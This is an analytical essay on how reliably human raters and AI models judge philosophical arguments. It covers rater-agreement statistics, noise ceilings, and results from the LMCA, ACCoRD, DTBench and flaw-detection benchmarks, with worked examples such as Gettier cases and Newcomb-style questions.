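Suppose two referees read 100 papers, accept the same 40, reject the same 40, and split evenly on the other 20. They agree 80 percent of the time. Since each accepts half the papers, chance would give 50 percent, and kappa is 0.6. Now suppose the editor consults the second referee only if the first one accepts. The two referees then have only 50 papers in common, and they both accept 40 and disagree on 10. They still agree 80 percent of the time, but the first referee accepted every paper in this group and the second accepted 80 percent, so chance would also give 80 percent. Kappa falls to zero, although neither referee judged any paper differently.

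Outside philosophy, agreement between referees is generally low. *Reviewer Archetypes* cites a 2010 meta-analysis by Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel that pooled 70 reliability figures from 48 studies of journal peer review. The mean kappa was 0.17, and measures based on correlation averaged 0.34. Theoretical physics may be the closest comparison to philosophy, since Williamson suggests that the two subjects resemble each other. *Can journal reviewers dependably assess rigour, significance, and originality* reports that physics referees agree only moderately even about rigour.

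Experts disagree partly because some are harsher than others. *reproducible peer review* discusses data from Rothwell and Martyn, who had panels of 14 or 16 reviewers rate conference abstracts in clinical neuroscience from 1 to 6. Differences between abstracts explained 11 to 15 percent of the variation in ratings, differences between reviewers explained 27 to 32 percent, and most of the variation came from neither. Consistent differences in harshness don't affect the correlation between two reviewers' ratings, but removing those differences here would only raise the share explained by the abstracts to between 15 and 22 percent.

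According to the abstract in Aarhus University's *New article by Brad Wray*, the philosopher Brad Wray argues that critics put too much emphasis on low agreement between referees, and he doesn't think it is damning for peer review. He is probably right about journals, where an editor may deliberately choose one referee who knows the history of a problem and another who can check the logic. Both reports can be useful even if their recommendations conflict. This defense doesn't apply to a benchmark that scores AI systems against human ratings, because disagreement between the raters directly reduces what we can learn from the score.

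The referee data is therefore weak evidence of how reliably philosophers could rate a short critique. That task should be easier than refereeing, since the rater has less to read and doesn't have to guess what a journal wants. The raters recruited by Cooper and colleagues provide more direct evidence. Their ceiling of about 85 implies much closer agreement than referees show.

### How noise caps an evaluator's score

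Suppose each critique has a true quality T, and a rater's score is T plus an error. The errors average zero, are equally variable for all raters, and are unrelated to T and to one another. When two raters score the same critiques, T is then the only thing that makes their scores move together, so the correlation between them is the share of the variation in one rater's scores that comes from T:

r = var(T) / (var(T) + var(error))

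A perfect evaluator returns T, but its scores won't correlate perfectly with a rater's because the rater's scores contain error. The correlation is the standard deviation of T divided by the standard deviation of the rater's scores, which equals the square root of r.

If two experts' ratings correlate at r = 0.72, a perfect evaluator's ratings would correlate with one expert's at √0.72, or about 0.85. That is below 1 but higher than the correlation between the two experts.

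If a model agrees with an expert more closely than a second expert does, much of its advantage may just be consistency, because its ratings don't vary with fatigue or boredom. Suppose the model's correlation with one expert is 0.80. Under the same assumptions, dividing 0.80 by the ceiling of 0.85 gives an estimated correlation with T of about 0.94, compared with 0.85 for a single expert. The model would then be better than one expert at estimating T, though possibly no better than the average of a few experts.

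Averaging several raters cancels some of their errors and raises the ceiling. If k raters score each critique, the correlation between their average and the average of another k such raters is kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), a result known as the Spearman-Brown formula. The ceiling is again the square root. For r = 0.72:

| Raters per critique | Correlation between two such averages | Ceiling for a perfect evaluator |
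|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

Adding a second rater raises the ceiling more than adding the next three combined. Noisier ratings require many more raters. If two journal referees correlate at 0.34, the mean in the 2010 meta-analysis, the ceiling is 0.58 with one referee, and reaching 0.85 requires averaging the ratings of five.

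The value of r also depends on which critiques people rate. Suppose r is 0.72, and removing the obviously bad critiques halves the variance in true quality. If the raters make the same errors as before, their correlation drops to 0.56, and the ceiling with one rater falls to 0.75. Ergo sends only a third of submissions to referees, which should reduce agreement between them in the same way. A dataset with many hopeless critiques will make raters look more reliable and an AI system look better. Comparing correlations or ceilings from two datasets therefore requires checking how much the critiques in each vary in quality.

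### Raters who make the same mistake

The calculation so far assumes that raters' errors are independent. But raters who share a prejudice, or misread a text in the same way, will also agree, as Unjournal points out. Philosophers can easily acquire the same prejudices, because they read many of the same books in graduate school and learn which kinds of argument impress their teachers.

Journals may reinforce this. Daily Nous' *Quality Control, Methodological Bias, and Persistent Disagreement in Philosophy* quotes an argument by Katzav and Vaesen, based partly on the history of the journal Mind, that peer review has favored some philosophical approaches over others and still does. If they are right, people who publish enough to count as experts have been selected for thinking alike.

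Shared error can make the ceiling too optimistic, and it can also reverse the ranking of two evaluators. Suppose that half of the variation in each rater's scores comes from the true quality of the critiques, 22 percent from a prejudice that all the raters share, and 28 percent from independent error. Two raters still correlate at 0.72, because the shared prejudice adds to their agreement. An evaluator that returns the true quality correlates with a single rater at √0.50, or about 0.71. An evaluator that returns the true quality plus the prejudice scores higher, at about 0.85, which equals the supposed ceiling.

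Adding more raters doesn't fix this, and the ratings alone wouldn't show which evaluator was accurate. As the number of raters grows, the biased evaluator's correlation with their average approaches 1, while the accurate evaluator's never exceeds about 0.83.

Defenders of collective judgment rely on the same independence assumption. In *Jury Theorems for Peer Review*, Arvan, Bright and Heesen (2025) argue that large numbers of readers would sort papers by quality better than a few referees. They start from Condorcet's jury theorem, on which a majority becomes more likely to be right as more people vote, as long as they vote independently and are right more than half the time on average. If each voter is right 51 percent of the time, 100 voters have about a 38 percent chance of reaching a wrong majority and an 8 percent chance of a tie. With 100,000 voters, the chance of a wrong majority falls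 to about one in 10 billion. But if they all learned the same mistake from the same textbook, the majority of 100,000 voters is hardly more reliable than a single voter.

Arvan and colleagues also assume that experts roughly share a standard of quality and can apply it better than chance. They argue that peer review would make no sense otherwise, so anyone whose opinion has been influenced by where a paper was published already accepts this assumption. This is a fair point against people who trust journals but distrust expert ratings of critiques, though it won't persuade a skeptic who distrusts both.

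Some philosophical judgments have survived long attack by people with good reason to overturn them. One example is Gettier's verdict that Smith's justified true belief isn't knowledge. Any philosopher who refuted it would have rescued a simple and attractive definition of knowledge, and probably become famous. Yet since 1963 most philosophers have accepted the verdict and tried to repair the definition.

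Surveys of non-philosophers have also challenged the verdict. In 2001 Weinberg, Nichols and Stich reported that Americans of East Asian descent often said that the person in a Gettier-style story does know, which would have suggested that philosophers had mistaken a local habit for a fact about knowledge. Later researchers with larger samples mostly failed to find the difference, and a study in Brazil, India, Japan and the United States found that most people in all four countries agree with philosophers that the person doesn't know. Graduate training in philosophy can't explain agreement among people who never had any. All human minds might still make the same mistake about Gettier cases, but that is a much bigger claim than that academics share a prejudice.

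This reply works for only a few judgments. Most critiques in a dataset are new, and nobody has spent sixty years trying to show that the raters were wrong about them. Some judgments have also held up less well than Gettier's. Logical positivists, for example, agreed for years about which arguments were worthless.

Researchers can at least rule out some sources of shared error by choosing raters who disagree about a critique's conclusion. If those who accept the conclusion and those who reject it give the critique similar scores, as Cooper and colleagues' raters did in one case, shared sympathy for the conclusion can't explain the agreement. The raters may still agree because they learned the same standards from the same teachers.

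## How closely AI ratings of arguments match expert ratings

The raters in that case belong to the team behind LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), Cooper and colleagues' dataset for measuring how well language models judge philosophical arguments. According to Epoch AI, it contains 560 positions, 1,461 critiques and 2,140 expert ratings.

### How the team built the dataset

The September 2025 paper on the dataset describes an earlier version with 442 positions and 951 critiques. Cooper and colleagues adapted 168 of the positions from books and 108 from magazines, blogs and online forums. Another 41 came from volunteers' philosophy coursework, and most of the rest came from language models, other datasets or the team itself. The topics include decision theory, ethics, philosophy of mind, politics and the risks of AI.

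Language models wrote about half of the critiques. The team generated a large number, had their best AI evaluators rate them all, and added the ones on which the evaluators disagreed most, along with some that the evaluators had rated highly, whether rightly or wrongly. This makes LMCA harder than a random sample of critiques would be, but it is hardest for the models whose ratings were used to select them. A newer model with different weaknesses may look better partly for that reason.

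Rating a critique of a short position takes about 5 to 15 minutes. Raters don't see where a critique came from, though they can often tell when a language model wrote it. If two raters give very different scores, they discuss the critique, and either can add a revised rating alongside the original if the other points out something they missed.

One position in the dataset is meant to derive an "ought" from an "is". Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. It follows that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, so two factual premises seem to lead to a moral conclusion.

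One critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is a bad objection, because the premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia thinks, and even someone who denies that Bertie has any such duty can accept it. Three raters gave the critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05. Another critique objects that the second premise contains a hidden "ought", since anyone who calls all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs true is committed to whatever she believes about people's duties. The same raters gave this critique 0.95, 1 and 1.

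Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, rated the bad critique 0.9. Its written reasoning correctly identified the premise as describing a belief, but still concluded that the premise contained a hidden moral claim. Cooper and colleagues consider this a fairly typical failure, in which the model reaches the wrong verdict with little reasoning. Showing models some rated examples first made them reason more thoroughly and prevented some of these mistakes.

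### Three ways to compare ratings

Mean squared error, the average squared difference between a model's ratings and the experts', favors models that avoid extreme ratings. Suppose the experts rate every critique either 0 or 1 and a model is right four times out of five. If it answers 0 or 1, its mean squared error is 0.20. If it answers 0.2 instead of 0 and 0.8 instead of 1, the error drops to 0.16, although it is no better at telling good critiques from bad ones. Cooper and colleagues found that only a few leading models had a lower squared error than a program that gave every critique the dataset's average score, which is a little over 0.3.

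The paper therefore uses two other measures. The LMCA scores that Epoch AI reports use a third, correlation. This table shows how the measures differ, using invented ratings of the two critiques of "knowledge is justified true belief." In the table, the model overrates the critique that says nobody is ever fully justified.

| Criterion | Gettier's cases: expert | Gettier's cases: model | "Nobody is fully justified": expert | "Nobody is fully justified": model |
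|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centrality | 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.9 |
| Strength | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Correctness | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Clarity | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Dead weight | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Single issue | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Overall | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.75 |

The weighted loss adds up the differences between the expert's and the model's ratings, so lower is better. Writing Δ for the size of a difference, it is:

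loss = 0.5 Δ(overall) + 0.2 Δ(centrality × strength) + 0.1 Δ(correctness) + 0.1 Δ(clarity) + 0.05 Δ(dead weight) + 0.05 Δ(single issue)

For Gettier's cases, the overall scores differ by 0.2, which adds 0.1 to the loss. Centrality times strength is 0.9 for the expert and 0.7 for the model, which adds 0.04. Correctness adds 0.005, for a total of 0.145. For the sceptical critique, the overall scores differ by 0.7, which adds 0.35. The products of centrality and strength are 0.02 and 0.72, which adds 0.14. Correctness and clarity together add 0.04, for a total of 0.53. The model's average loss on the two critiques is about 0.34.

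The formula multiplies centrality by strength because raters often can't tell which of the two is low. The expert in the table thinks the sceptical critique attacks a claim that isn't part of the position, and gives it a centrality of 0.05 and a strength of 0.4. Another expert might see it as a very weak attack on the whole definition, and give it a centrality of 1 and a strength of 0.02. Both products are 0.02, because the two experts agree about how much damage the critique does.

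The formula has one exception, because a rater can't judge how true or central a critique is without understanding it. If the expert scores a critique below 0.5 for clarity, only the clarity and overall scores count, and they count equally.

The weighted pairwise ranking error measures only whether the model ranks two critiques of the same position in the right order. If the order is wrong, the penalty is the difference between the expert's overall scores. A tie gets half that penalty, and the right order gets none. Here the model scores the sceptical critique 0.75 and the other 0.7, while the expert scored them 0.05 and 0.9, so the penalty is 0.85. If the expert had scored the two critiques 0.45 and 0.43, the penalty for the same mistake would have been only 0.02, which is sensible because such a small difference could easily be noise.

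Suppose the model now raises its overall score for Gettier's cases from 0.7 to 0.76. Its ranking error falls from 0.85 to zero, but its average weighted loss only falls from about 0.34 to 0.32, because it still rates a nearly worthless critique very highly. The ranking error is therefore more useful for picking the best of several critiques, and the weighted loss for judging whether a critique is any good.

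With only two critiques, the correlation between the model's scores and the expert's can only be −1 or 1, and this small change switches it between them. Correlation becomes informative with hundreds of critiques. Unlike the ranking error, it also compares critiques of different positions, so a model has to score a good objection to utilitarianism higher than a bad objection to approval voting.

### How well models do

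Cooper and colleagues tested about 40 models in 2025, using Emery Cooper's ratings as the standard. Some of their results were:

| Model | Weighted pairwise ranking error | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.080 | 0.211 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 | 0.222 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 0.103 | 0.290 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.115 | 0.319 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.127 | 0.338 |
| GPT-4o | 0.146 | 0.365 |
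| Claude 3 Opus | 0.148 | 0.360 |
| Random guessing | 0.173 | not reported |

Random guessing gets half of all pairs wrong on average, so its error of 0.173 in the first column is half the average difference between the expert's two scores. A model that got every pair wrong would therefore have an error of about 0.35. GPT-5's error of 0.080 is 23 percent of that maximum, compared with 42 percent for GPT-4o and 50 percent for guessing. GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, was not much better than chance at telling good critiques from bad ones. The errors are uncertain by around 0.02 either way, so the order of neighbouring models means little.

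Newer and larger models mostly did better, and the ranking roughly matched how good the models were at other tasks. This somewhat supports the idea that philosophical ability comes with general ability. But letting models reason at length before answering made little difference. It lowered Claude Opus 4.1's ranking error from 0.090 to 0.086 and raised Claude Sonnet 4's from 0.098 to 0.112, and both changes could be due to chance. The paper's best guess is that developers train this kind of reasoning mostly on mathematics and code, and that it doesn't carry over to philosophy. If so, training on verifiable questions may not be enough to make models good at philosophy. However, the result is more than a year old, and it covers only how models reason by default, which better prompts might improve.

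The team's newer results appear in the Conceptual Reasoning Index (CRI), a broader measure than LMCA. LMCA makes up 60 percent of it. Another 20 percent comes from ACCoRD, which tests whether a model's stated probabilities and preferences are consistent, and the last 20 percent from DTBench, a set of decision theory questions with correct answers. In the results Cooper and colleagues published for August 10, 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored highest, at 73.6, with a margin of error of 2.1.

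The ceiling is 85 for LMCA and about 100 for each of the other two tests, so the ceiling for the index is 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91.

The index score also implies a minimum LMCA score for Opus 5. Perfect scores on the other two tests would contribute 40 points, so LMCA would have to contribute the remaining 33.6, which requires an LMCA score of 56. If Opus 5 lost a combined 30 points on the other two tests, its LMCA score would be 66.

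Most critiques have only one rating, so a ceiling of 85 implies that a second human expert would score about 72. Opus 5 probably still scored below that in August, since Cooper and colleagues describe agreement among their raters as high compared with agreement between people and models. If the raters' errors are independent, an LMCA score between 56 and 72 would mean a correlation of 0.66 to 0.85 with the critiques' true quality.

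The gap may not last, because the most capable models' index scores have risen roughly linearly since late 2024, with no sign of levelling off. Cooper and colleagues extrapolate from this trend and loosely estimate that LMCA will start to saturate around August 2027. After that, better models would no longer score noticeably higher, and researchers could not use LMCA to tell whether AI systems had overtaken the people who rated it.

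### Everyday arguments

Researchers compared machine and human judgments of arguments well before LMCA, mostly on everyday topics. Around 2020, IBM's Project Debater produced several datasets in which crowd workers gave arguments a single score or chose the better of two. Cooper and colleagues point out that these arguments are only one or two sentences long, so they contain little to evaluate.

*Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) compared language models with human judges on longer texts, using more than 600 debate speeches. Larger models came close to individual people's judgments in some respects, but their overall pattern of judgments differed substantially. A correlation can miss some differences of this kind, such as a tendency to score every speech too high.

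A 2026 study of everyday arguments used pairwise comparisons and reported a Cohen's kappa of 0.493 for the best AI model. The study used the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each argument a quality score and assumes that an argument with score a beats one with score b with probability eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ). An argument that scores one point higher should then win about 73 percent of comparisons, so even good judges should sometimes disagree.

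The kappa of 0.493 can't be compared directly with the much higher correlations on LMCA, because the two measures use different scales. If each argument in a pair is equally likely to be the better one, this kappa means agreement on about 75 percent of pairs. Two sets of normally distributed scores that correlate at 0.70 would agree about as often. The conversion is rough because LMCA scores aren't normally distributed, with many critiques scoring close to 0. Still, it suggests that models may be about as good at judging everyday arguments as philosophical ones, and that much of the apparent difference comes from the choice of measure. Kappa also counts every pair equally, including near ties, whereas correlation gives more weight to critiques that are clearly good or clearly bad.

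The tasks also differ. Someone judging a debate speech has to consider its organisation, style and tone as well as its arguments, while LMCA's raters mainly assess how far a critique refutes a particular position. For example, an audience might be impressed to hear that most philosophers reject dualism, the view that the mind is not physical. But a critique of dualism that says only this gets zero for strength under LMCA's rubric, because it gives no reason to think dualism is false. A model could therefore be good at predicting how audiences react and bad at LMCA, or the reverse.

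### One main rater and a closed dataset

Emery Cooper rated all but 16 of the 1,461 critiques. There are 2,140 ratings in total, so at least 782 critiques, more than half, have only one rating. For those critiques, "the average of the experts' ratings" is one person's rating, so a skeptic can reasonably say that LMCA measures how well a model predicts Cooper's ratings.

This can matter a lot for individual critiques. One position holds that poverty doesn't reduce anyone's freedom, because only interference by other people can do that. One critique of it compares two people without legs, one born that way and one whose government removed them at birth. According to the critique, it would be odd to call the first person free to walk and the second unfree. Three raters gave this critique overall scores of 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78, but Cooper gave it 0.35, which brought the average to 0.63. If Cooper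 had been the only rater, a model that scored the critique as the other three did would have lost points.

The team's main evidence in reply is that other raters predicted Cooper's first ratings better than GPT-5 did. The table shows the weighted losses of three colleagues and GPT-5 against those ratings.

| Rater | Critiques also rated by Cooper | Rater's loss | GPT-5's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caspar Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
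| Alexander Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |
| Chi Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |

So Cooper's ratings are not merely personal taste. However, the comparison only covers GPT-5, and newer models have probably closed some of the gap.

The team also ran a more careful test on 52 critiques of 19 positions. Four people rated all of the critiques and two more rated some, at first without seeing each other's scores. They then spent seven or eight hours in meetings discussing their disagreements, with instructions not to change a score just because others disagreed. The raters' average loss against the final average rating ranged from 0.081 to 0.127 before the discussion and from 0.058 to 0.069 afterwards. GPT-5's average loss was 0.169.

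The test somewhat exaggerates people's advantage over GPT-5, because each rater's own final score is part of the average and GPT-5's isn't. On the critiques that all six people rated, the least accurate initial ratings had a loss of 0.149, hardly better than GPT-5's 0.153. Only three large disagreements between raters remained after discussion. The most common causes of disagreement were different readings of the position or critique and different views about how much detail a refutation needs. Clashing intuitions, as in the example about freedom, caused far fewer disagreements. This is encouraging for the project, since more context can resolve a misreading but not a clash of intuitions.

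In the same test, Cooper's first ratings had a loss of 0.123 against the final average, which fell to 0.077 when she rechecked them before any discussion. Elsewhere in the dataset, she has rechecked the ratings on which she differed most from the strongest AI evaluators. This is an efficient way to find her mistakes, but it misses any that she shares with the evaluators. Her revisions will also tend to move towards the models' ratings, which raises the models' scores. This effect may be small, because in the 52-critique test, seeing the AI evaluators' judgments seemed to add little to the benefit of checking again.

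Cooper and colleagues also warn that a model could do well on LMCA without understanding the arguments. Critiques by language models are disproportionately weak, and the long ones that the team wrote are almost always strong. Suppose half the critiques come from models and average 0.2, the other half come from people and average 0.45, and the standard deviation of all the scores is 0.33. An evaluator that could only tell whether a model or a person wrote each critique would have a correlation of 0.38 with the experts, or an LMCA score of 38. These averages are invented, but they show that an evaluator could earn the first few dozen points on LMCA without understanding the arguments. Comparing models only on critiques by the same kind of author would remove this shortcut.

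Outsiders can't easily run such a check, because the dataset isn't public and researchers have to ask Redwood Research for access. Keeping it private does keep the ratings out of the text that future models learn from. Some people outside the team have used the dataset, and *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* tested its models on it, but using the ratings is different from auditing them. At 5 to 15 minutes per critique, a second complete set of ratings would take between 120 and 365 hours, or about 10 to 30 hours each for a dozen philosophers. It would take longer if many of the positions are long.

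Philosophers with no connection to the team would be particularly useful as raters, because the team's members have spent many hours learning to agree with one another. For example, all three raters thought one critique refuted the argument about Aunt Dahlia. A defender of the argument could reply that the second premise doesn't imply that anyone should do anything, since it doesn't mention what Aunt Dahlia believes, and that a moral conclusion only follows once the first premise supplies one of her moral beliefs. The raters may have considered this reply and rejected it, perhaps correctly. But a philosopher who found it convincing would give the critique a much lower score, and a model that gave a similar score would be marked wrong.

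## Tests that do not depend on expert opinion

When a philosopher disagrees with LMCA's raters about Aunt Dahlia, neither side can prove the other wrong. But logic or arithmetic determines the right answer to some questions, and researchers can create more questions with known answers by deliberately damaging a good argument. An AI system that gets these wrong has made a mistake, whatever anyone thinks of the raters. A good score is harder to interpret, and what it shows varies a lot from test to test.

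### Contradictions between a model's own answers

ACCoRD (Assessment of Consistency in Conceptual Reasoning Domains) tests a model's consistency without an answer key. Cooper and colleagues ask one instance of a model for a probability or a preference ordering, ask another instance a related question, and check whether the answers are compatible. Using separate instances prevents the model from adjusting its second answer to fit its first.

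Let A be the claim that knowledge requires something more than justified true belief, and let B be the claim that no belief resting on a false step is knowledge. Suppose one instance gives A a probability of 0.60, and another gives "A and B" a probability of 0.70. These answers are inconsistent because A is true whenever A and B are both true, so P(A) must be at least as high as P(A and B).

We can tell that the model could do better without knowing whether A or B is true. Suppose it had answered 0.65 to both questions. For each pair of answers, the table shows the sum of the squared differences between the answers and the truth, counting a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0.

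| If in fact | Error of 0.60 and 0.70 | Error of 0.65 and 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| A and B are both true | 0.250 | 0.245 |
| A is true and B is false | 0.650 | 0.545 |
| A is false | 0.850 | 0.845 |

The consistent answers are closer to the truth in every row.

AI models wrote nearly 14,000 constraints of 18 types for ACCoRD, and an automated pipeline checked them. Cooper and colleagues then checked and approved 567, and only those count towards the index. Human checking matters because ambiguous wording can make compatible answers look contradictory. The approved constraints average about 32 per type, too few to tell much about how well a model handles any one type. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) tests similar relations (negation, implication, transitivity and mutual exclusivity) on everyday facts, such as that a golden retriever is a dog.

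Some older consistency tests have become too easy. *LogiConBench* (2026) reports that the best models exceed 95 percent on existing benchmarks, but that language models still often contradict themselves on simple inferences. In August 2026, the best models still scored well below the maximum on ACCoRD.

Failing a consistency test is more informative than passing one. Cooper and colleagues treat inconsistency on a set of questions as a good sign that people shouldn't trust the model's reasoning there by default. But suppose a system assigns probability one to the claim that knowledge is justified true belief, and zero to anything that conflicts with it. It would answer that Smith knows the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket, and it would attribute knowledge in every other Gettier case too. Its answers would never contradict each other, but most philosophers would say they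 are wrong about knowledge. Training a model only to be consistent might produce a system like this.

Inconsistency can also show that a model has an ability it isn't using. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou report that models write faulty proof steps but reject the same steps when they see them in isolation. This is mildly encouraging for using models as evaluators, since evaluating a proof requires judging its steps rather than writing them.

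### Decision theory with an answer key

DTBench (Decision Theory Benchmark) consists of multiple-choice questions about situations like Newcomb's problem, in which an agent's choice is evidence about what a predictor or a copy of the agent has done. According to Epoch AI, 407 of the questions have objectively correct answers. Another 130 are about attitudes, such as whether to take one box or two, and don't count towards the score.

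The following question is invented, but it shows how a contested puzzle can have an uncontested answer:

> An open box contains $1,000. A closed box contains $1,000,000 if a predictor expected you to take only the closed box, and nothing if it expected you to take both. Whatever you choose, the predictor is right with probability p. How high must p be before evidential decision theory recommends taking only the closed box? (a) Just over 50.05 percent. (b) Just over 75 percent. (c) Just over 99.9 percent.

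Evidential decision theory recommends the choice with the highest expected payoff given that the agent makes it. Someone who takes only the closed box finds the million if the predictor was right, so the expected payoff is 1,000,000p. Someone who takes both gets $1,000 for certain, plus the million if the predictor was wrong, so the expected payoff is 1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − p). The first is larger when 2,000,000p is more than 1,001,000, which means p is above 0.5005, so the answer is (a).

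A model that relied on memory could easily choose (c), because the predictor in the usual story is almost never wrong. Causal decision theorists, who care only about what a choice causes, would take both boxes at any value of p, because the contents are already fixed and the second box adds $1,000 either way. But the question is what evidential decision theory recommends, not whether to follow it, so they can do the same calculation and will also answer (a).

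Cooper and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, answered 98 percent of DTBench correctly, or about 399 of 407 questions. Guessing would score 40 percent. If the model guessed whenever it didn't know the answer, it knew about 97 percent of the answers. Caspar Oesterheld, who has published on decision theory, wrote the vast majority of the questions, so memory is unlikely to explain much of the result. Emery Cooper independently validated all of them, which makes a faulty answer key less likely.

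So the claim that language models can't reason about philosophical material at all is no longer plausible. But decision theory is one of the most mathematical parts of philosophy, and even the best models remain well below the ceiling on LMCA. A model can work out exactly what a theory implies and still misjudge whether an objection weakens the theory.

### Rebuilding a published argument

An evaluator has to know how an argument works before it can judge an objection to it. *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?* (Kierans, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) tests this with arguments from three Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy articles, on consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics. A language model extracted the premises and conclusions, then experts reviewed the arguments and kept about two thirds. The models being tested are given the premises and asked for the conclusion, or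 the reverse.

One of the arguments concerns an imaginary experience machine that guarantees maximum pleasure but cuts its user off from reality. If pleasure and pain were all that mattered, refusing the machine would be irrational. But refusing isn't irrational, because friendship, knowledge and achievement are valuable apart from the pleasure they bring. The conclusion is that pleasure is not the only thing of intrinsic value.

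Another language model compares the answers with the key and computes an F1 score from two numbers. Precision (P) is the share of the model's claims that match the key, and recall (R) is the share of the key's claims that the model found:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose a model lists the right conclusion about the experience machine along with three wrong ones. Its recall is 1 and its precision is 0.25, so its F1 is 0.4. A model that gave only the right conclusion would score 1, although both identified the right conclusion.

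Twelve models scored only between 0.39 and 0.51, but when Kierans and colleagues read one model's reasoning, they found that it had lost many points for reasons like the one above. Models also sometimes split a conclusion such as "deception and breaking promises are wrong" into two correct halves, and the grader could give zero because neither half matched the whole conclusion.

Follow-up experiments on five models confirmed that the format affected scores. On questions about premises, telling Claude Opus 4.5 how many to list raised its F1 from 0.51 to 0.66, and three other models improved by similar amounts. With the best format for each model, all five scored between 0.65 and 0.68. Choosing the best format after seeing the results inflates these scores, but using one improved format for all five models still raised the average from 0.51 to 0.58.

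When the researchers removed the encyclopedia passage from the questions about conclusions, scores barely fell and often rose. The models apparently knew these famous arguments already, so the benchmark doesn't show how well they would analyse an unfamiliar one.

The answer key also relies more on opinion than the keys for ACCoRD and DTBench do. A single annotator built it from one model's reading of the articles. The grader's agreement with a human was only moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.52. Nobody has measured how philosophers would score.

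A near-perfect score on reconstructing unfamiliar arguments would be useful, because an evaluator that misunderstands a position can't judge objections to it. But the score wouldn't show whether the system can tell good arguments from bad ones. For example, the critique claiming that nobody is ever fully justified is very easy to reconstruct, so a system could do that without being able to judge the critique.

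### Finding a planted flaw

Researchers can test that ability without asking anyone for a rating. They take a sound argument, introduce a flaw into one step, and check whether the evaluator notices. The largest recent example, *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026), uses designs for machine-learning experiments. It contains 1,858 pairs, each with a design from a published paper and a copy with one methodological flaw, such as measuring the wrong thing or giving one method an unfair advantage. A typical design is about 1,050 words long, and the edit changes about 2 percent of the text.

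A model has to choose the sounder of two designs and gets credit only if it chooses correctly in both orders, so guessing would score 25 percent. Claude Opus 5 scored 77.9 percent. This score understates its ability because Ebadian and colleagues removed pairs that several models found easy, and because people who checked a sample judged only about 86 percent of the pairs valid. A perfect evaluator that chose the original design in half of the invalid pairs would score 93 percent.

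The order of the two designs had a large effect. Claude Opus 4.6 was right in about 66 percent of single presentations, but it was right in both orders for only 43 percent of pairs. For about 46 percent of pairs, it was right in one order and wrong in the other, usually doing better when the original came first. In those cases, its explanation still identified the planted flaw 92 percent of the time, according to another AI model that compared the explanation with the flaw. Opus 4.6 could therefore often find a flaw, but not consistently. Philosophers' judgments about trolley cases similarly depend on which case they read first.

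Models also gave bad reasons for preferring the damaged design. One identified an information leak in a design but preferred the design because it openly disclosed the leak. Another preferred a design because it followed common practice. An evaluator of philosophy could make both mistakes, for example by rewarding a critique for clearly stating the assumption that ruins it.

Ebadian and colleagues describe several related tests on scientific papers. FLAWS and PaperAudit-Bench insert errors into papers and test whether models detect them. Dycke and Gurevych introduced faults into the reasoning in papers to see whether automatically generated reviews would reflect them. SPOT uses real errors from papers that were later corrected or retracted.

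Nobody seems to have published a test like this for philosophical arguments, although it would be fairly easy to build. Suppose an editor changes Gettier's story about the job so that Smith has only a hunch that Jones will get it, not the president's assurance. Smith still has a true belief that isn't knowledge, so the verdict is the same. But because the belief is no longer justified, the definition of knowledge as justified true belief also implies that Smith doesn't know, and the case is no longer a counterexample to it. A model that relies on recognising the story and remembering the verdict will miss this, so the test should distinguish it from a model that follows the argument.

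The comparison also avoids some disagreements between philosophers. A philosopher who thinks Smith does know in the original story can still agree that the edit made Gettier's argument worse. People would need to check edits to less famous arguments, because deleting a controversial premise could improve an argument.

A high score would show that an evaluator catches the kinds of flaw people know how to plant. Dai's objection to testing still applies, since a test cannot include a kind of mistake nobody has recognised. Real arguments can also fail without any single faulty step, for instance when several premises are each a little too convenient. SPOT's approach would be hard to copy in philosophy, because journals there rarely retract a paper just because its argument fails.

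### Models that have never heard of Gettier

A historical backtest could include mistakes that nobody recognised at the time. Researchers would ask a model trained only on text from before a certain date to judge arguments whose standing became clear later. For example, they could give a model with no text from after 1962 the definition of knowledge as justified true belief, Gettier's two cases against it and several weaker critiques, and see whether it ranked Gettier's cases near the top.

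Telling a current model to ignore everything after 1962 wouldn't work. In an example from *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (2026), models asked to describe Twitter as of May 2015 include facts about Elon Musk's later purchase of the company. Stronger models leak such knowledge more fluently. Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, add that the problem is worse when later knowledge is only causally related to the question. A model could avoid mentioning Gettier and still judge short definitions of knowledge more harshly because of his work.

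Several groups have therefore trained models from scratch on old text. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), trained on English text from before 1931. TypewriterLM has a cutoff of 1913, and *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of 2,344 historical events, partly to check that the cutoff holds. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) lists other models, including the Ranke-4B models, whose cutoffs range from 1913 to 1946.

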